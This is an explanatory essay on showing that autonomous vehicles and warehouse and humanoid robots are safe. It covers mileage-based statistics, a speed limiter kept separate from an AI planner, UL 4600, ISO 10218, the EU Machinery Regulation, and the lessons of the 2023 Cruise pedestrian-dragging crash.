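Road testing of automated cars is the best-known attempt to establish safety by experience alone. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark.

They started with the most favourable case, in which the cars never kill anyone. If R is the chance of completing a mile without a death and C is the required confidence, the zero-failure bound gives the number of miles as

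> n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

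Estimating the death rate takes far longer than setting an upper limit on it. To estimate it to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Setting an upper limit on the injury rate takes less driving because injuries are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough, which the fleet could drive in roughly two months.

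Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show safety by test driving alone before selling the cars. That still holds for a new system, but the 100-car fleet they assumed now looks small. Three thousand cars on the same schedule would cover 275 million miles in five months, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Such mileage is good evidence about cars already in use, but it accumulates only after the first cars have exposed other road users to risk, and a major software update weakens it.

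The benchmark also covers every kind of road and weather, and it includes motorcycles, whose riders die at more than 20 times the overall rate. A robotaxi that stays on city streets in a dry climate has a much narrower operational design domain, so its developer should compare it with human drivers on those streets. Its record there would be little evidence of how it handles snow.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an engineers' mailing-list discussion from December 2025, objects that the calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. No company would put a car on the road without extensive precautions, which give some confidence in its safety beforehand. The contributor would rather calculate how much the driving adds to that confidence. This approach is more realistic and can reduce the mileage a developer needs, but someone has to justify the starting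 confidence. The simple calculation is still a useful check on a company that claims a very low death rate after a few million miles.

### A limiter for the warehouse robot

Because the planner is hard to grade, the integrator can split the robot's control system in two so that the safety of people in the aisles depends on the planner as little as possible. The planner chooses routes, and nobody claims that its choices are safe. A separate limiter reads the scanner, calculates the highest safe speed and slows the robot if the planner commands a higher one. The limiter is a short, conventional program on its own hardware, and the planner cannot change it. In ISO and IEC's terms, this keeps the AI outside the safety function.

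The earlier safety case for this robot covered a person standing still. A person walking towards the robot needs more room, because they keep closing the gap while it brakes. The limiter has to keep this inequality true:

> vt + v²/2a + w(t + v/a) ≤ d

Here v is the robot's speed, t its reaction time, a its braking rate, w the person's walking speed and d the distance at which the scanner detects them. The first two terms are the distance the robot travels before it stops, and the third is the distance the person walks in that time. Suppose t is 0.2 seconds, a is 1 metre per second squared (gentle enough to keep the crate in place) and w is 1.6 metres a second. All the figures are for illustration:

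| Situation | Distance available | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Person standing still, robot allowed 2 metres to stop | 2 metres | 1.8 metres a second |
| Person walking towards the robot in an open aisle | 3 metres | 1.1 metres a second |
| Person who might step out from behind a rack | 1 metre | 0.3 metres a second |

A robot that passed every test at 1.8 metres a second with a stationary dummy would be too fast for a real aisle. Near the ends of racks it would have to move very slowly, which the operator may not like. With the formula, the operator can work out how much safety would slow the robot down before buying it.

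The limiter supports several claims well, including that the robot will stay below the calculated speed when the scanner reports a person, whatever route the planner chooses. Engineers can assign the hardware behind this claim a performance level, and they can test the program's logic exhaustively or prove it correct. The claim also still holds after a change of planner, because the new planner has no more control over the limiter than the old one had. This removes much of the retesting that the operator had failed to assign to anyone.

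Other claims remain open:

- **Whether the scanner sees everyone.** A performance level covers a scanner that breaks, but not a working scanner that misses a dark jacket. Car makers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without any fault.
- **Whether the floor is dry.** On a wet floor the real braking rate is lower than a, so the calculated speed is too high.
- **Whether the load is safe.** The planner could pick up a badly stacked crate that topples at any speed.
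- **Whether stopping is safe.** A robot that halts in front of a fire exit satisfies the limiter and endangers everyone in the building.
- **Whether people leave it switched on.** If the planner keeps choosing crowded aisles, the robot will stop constantly, and a frustrated shift manager may ask a technician to disable the limiter.

The planner therefore still needs tests, but the integrator can aim them at these gaps instead of at every possible collision. The split also works better in a warehouse than on a road, because a slow robot can nearly always stop, while a car that brakes hard on a motorway to avoid a crash may cause one.

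### A safety case or a specification

The most developed standards for machines like these differ in how much they leave to the designer. UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL Standards & Engagement, requires a safety case for an autonomous product. ISO 10218 sets specific requirements for industrial robots.

Work on UL 4600 grew out of conversations that followed an event in April 2018, a month after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The standard does not prescribe particular equipment, such as lidar, the laser sensing that many automated cars use, though Deborah Prince, who managed the project, expected people to assume that it would. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), is a general framework with light road vehicles as its worked example.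 The third edition added self-driving lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

In UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, a safety case applies to a stated use in a stated environment. The standard includes long lists of prompts for what the case might have to cover, from data integrity to the vehicle's interactions with people who aren't driving it. The lists are deliberately incomplete, and design teams are expected to add their own items. The standard describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. It also requires a security plan but leaves most of the detail to others.

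ISO 10218 has two parts, one for the robot and one for the finished installation. ISO (2025) published the third edition of the first part in February 2025, replacing the 2011 edition. The standard still requires a risk assessment, but it also specifies many safety measures directly. When a technician programs a robot by hand in reduced-speed mode, the end of its arm may move no faster than 250 millimetres a second. The technician's handset needs a three-position switch that lets the robot move only while the technician holds it in the middle position. The robot stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either.

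| | UL 4600 | ISO 10218:2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Autonomous products, mainly road vehicles | Industrial robots and their installation |
| Main requirement | A complete, well-supported safety case | Protective measures and safety functions, with required performance |
| Choice of technology | The developer's | Restricted where the standard names a device |
| Acceptable risk | The developer sets it | Partly built into the limits |
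| Typical check | Does the evidence support each claim? | Does the arm stay below 250 millimetres a second? |
| New hazard | The team has to add it to the case | The risk assessment has to find it, or the committee has to revise the standard |

The requirement for a three-position switch fails the substitution test, since a robot that takes spoken instructions from across the room may have no handset to put the switch on. For robots that do have a handset, the requirement is based on knowledge about human reflexes that a new company might otherwise learn from an accident.

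The freedom UL 4600 gives developers has a different drawback. UL says the standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, so a developer could build a sound case for a weak claim. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts inside the company judge its technical substance. The developer does not have to make the case public, and the assessor's report describes how far the product conforms to the standard without disclosing what the case contains. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis would learn from the report that a safety case exists, but would have to ask to see the case itself.

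The two approaches can work together. The warehouse integrator could write a safety case for the whole robot and use conformity with ISO 10218 as evidence for the part about the arm. The wheels need another standard, ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks, because ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around. Only the safety case would require the integrator to consider what happens when the arm reaches out while the wheels are turning.

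### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

Most machine-safety rules assume that a machine is safe when its power is off. This is roughly true of a robot arm bolted to the floor. But a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so an emergency stop that cuts the power could make it fall on the person who pressed the button.

IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when stationary. Factories already use balancing robots, but the British standards body BSI explains that ISO 10218 omits the risks of robots moving around, ISO 3691-4 excludes self-balancing robots, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply in industrial settings. Research has a similar gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with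 physical safety, while fewer examined cybersecurity or standards.

ISO 25785-1 should fill the industrial part of the gap. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning that they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes robots with any number of legs or wheels, so it depends on the hazard rather than on a humanoid shape. The standard was still a committee draft in June 2026, with at least one more round of voting to come. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, published by Novanta, which takes part in the drafting, gives a three-year timetable from July 2025, so the standard would reach factories in mid-2028. It will not apply to homes or public places, and a separate second part will cover installation.

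China is moving faster and plans to make some of its rules compulsory. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that in December the ministry opened a week of consultation on plans for mandatory standards, including some for mechanical and electrical safety. Another, on ethical design, would require robots to keep reminding people that they are robots and to have a single control that turns off any emotional mode. These standards are still at the planning stage, so it is not yet settled how specific the safety requirements will be.

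### What the Machinery Regulation adds in January 2027

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive for machines sold in the EU. Like the AI Act, it sets essential requirements and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards where they can, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about any remaining risks.

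Several requirements read as if their drafters had the warehouse robot in mind:

- A machine whose behaviour changes through learning must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- Neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.
- An autonomous mobile machine must work inside a protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both where the risk assessment requires it.
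- A remote supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself whatever the supervisor orders.
- The machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

The planner could not raise the robot's speed limit, and the supervisor's screen could not have a button to override the limiter. Most of these requirements pass the substitution test. They also don't specify the distances and failure rates, so someone else has to set them.

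The rules for conformity assessment are less neutral. The Regulation splits its list of product categories with serious inherent risks into two groups. An outside body must take part in assessing products in the first group, while manufacturers can assess their own products in the second if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards. Ordinary devices that detect people are in the second group, but safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" are in the first. The integrator could therefore need an outside assessor if it replaced its laser scanner with cameras and a learning system that did the same job.

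Naming a technique in this way can be justified, because one of the European Union's grounds for putting a product in the stricter group is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and machine learning is a fair example. The European Commission can move a category later if assessment methods improve. The wording is less satisfactory, because a network trained once and then frozen does not evolve while the robot works. A manufacturer might therefore argue that it falls outside the category, even though it is just as hard to inspect.

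The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act moved most of the technical rules for AI in machines to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) expects this to spare manufacturers a second conformity assessment, but notes that this depends on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet. Until it does, the European Union lets manufacturers rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards, most of which are also unfinished. For at least part of the period before August 2028, robot makers may therefore have binding general duties but very little official detail on how to meet them.

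Motor vehicles are outside the Machinery Regulation and have their own approval rules, many of them negotiated by countries at the United Nations. UN Regulation 157, from 2020, covers only automated lane-keeping. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a much broader draft for automated driving and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring of vehicles in use. Its method is close to that of UL 4600, but a public authority examines the safety case before it approves the vehicle.

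### The Cruise crash and what comes after a collision

Most of these documents focus on preventing collisions. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed that a machine's behaviour after a collision can matter as much. A human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres.

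Investigators hired by Cruise found that the software had misread the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is normally sensible after a minor bump, because a stationary car in traffic is a hazard. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month, and in November the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a crash.

UL 4600 is broad enough to cover what a car does after a collision, because the safety case has to include essentially everything that safety depends on. But a developer could have met that requirement with the claim that "after a collision, the car moves to a safe place", supported by thousands of successful manoeuvres. The claim has an obvious defeater, which is that the car may not know where the injured person is. The standard doesn't guarantee that anyone will raise this, and an assessor who mainly checks completeness and traceability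 could miss it.

ISO 10218 does not apply to cars, but its approach would have been more useful at the critical moment. After an emergency stop, an industrial robot stays still until a person deliberately resets it. The standard has also long required a way to move the arm without drive power, so that colleagues can free someone it has trapped. A car that followed the reset rule would not have dragged anyone. However, it would also have blocked the street after every minor collision, and San Francisco's fire department was already complaining about driverless cars blocking its crews. Factories can accept the rule because they can keep traffic away from a stopped robot.

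The Machinery Regulation falls between the two. A machine may normally restart only when a person operates a control. In automatic mode it may restart by itself if this "does not lead to a hazardous situation". The Cruise software in effect applied that test and reached the wrong result. The manufacturer's instructions must also explain what to do after an accident and how to rescue people quickly and gently. This helps colleagues who come to the rescue, but the robot may move before they arrive.

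For the warehouse robot, the operator could close the gap with a requirement of its own (the figures are invented):

After a collision or an unexplained jolt, the robot must hold its position and its load, regardless of the planner's commands. Only a person who can see all the way around the robot may release it from this hold. Two workers must be able to free someone trapped under the robot within one minute, without using its motors.

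The limiter can enforce the first sentence using only a contact sensor and a rule that the planner cannot cancel, without interpreting what happened. The integrator can test the rule by placing a dummy's leg under a wheel and having the planner command full speed. Choosing how strong a jolt should trigger the stop is harder, because too low a threshold will make the robot freeze at every bump in the floor and too high a threshold could let a wheel roll onto a foot.
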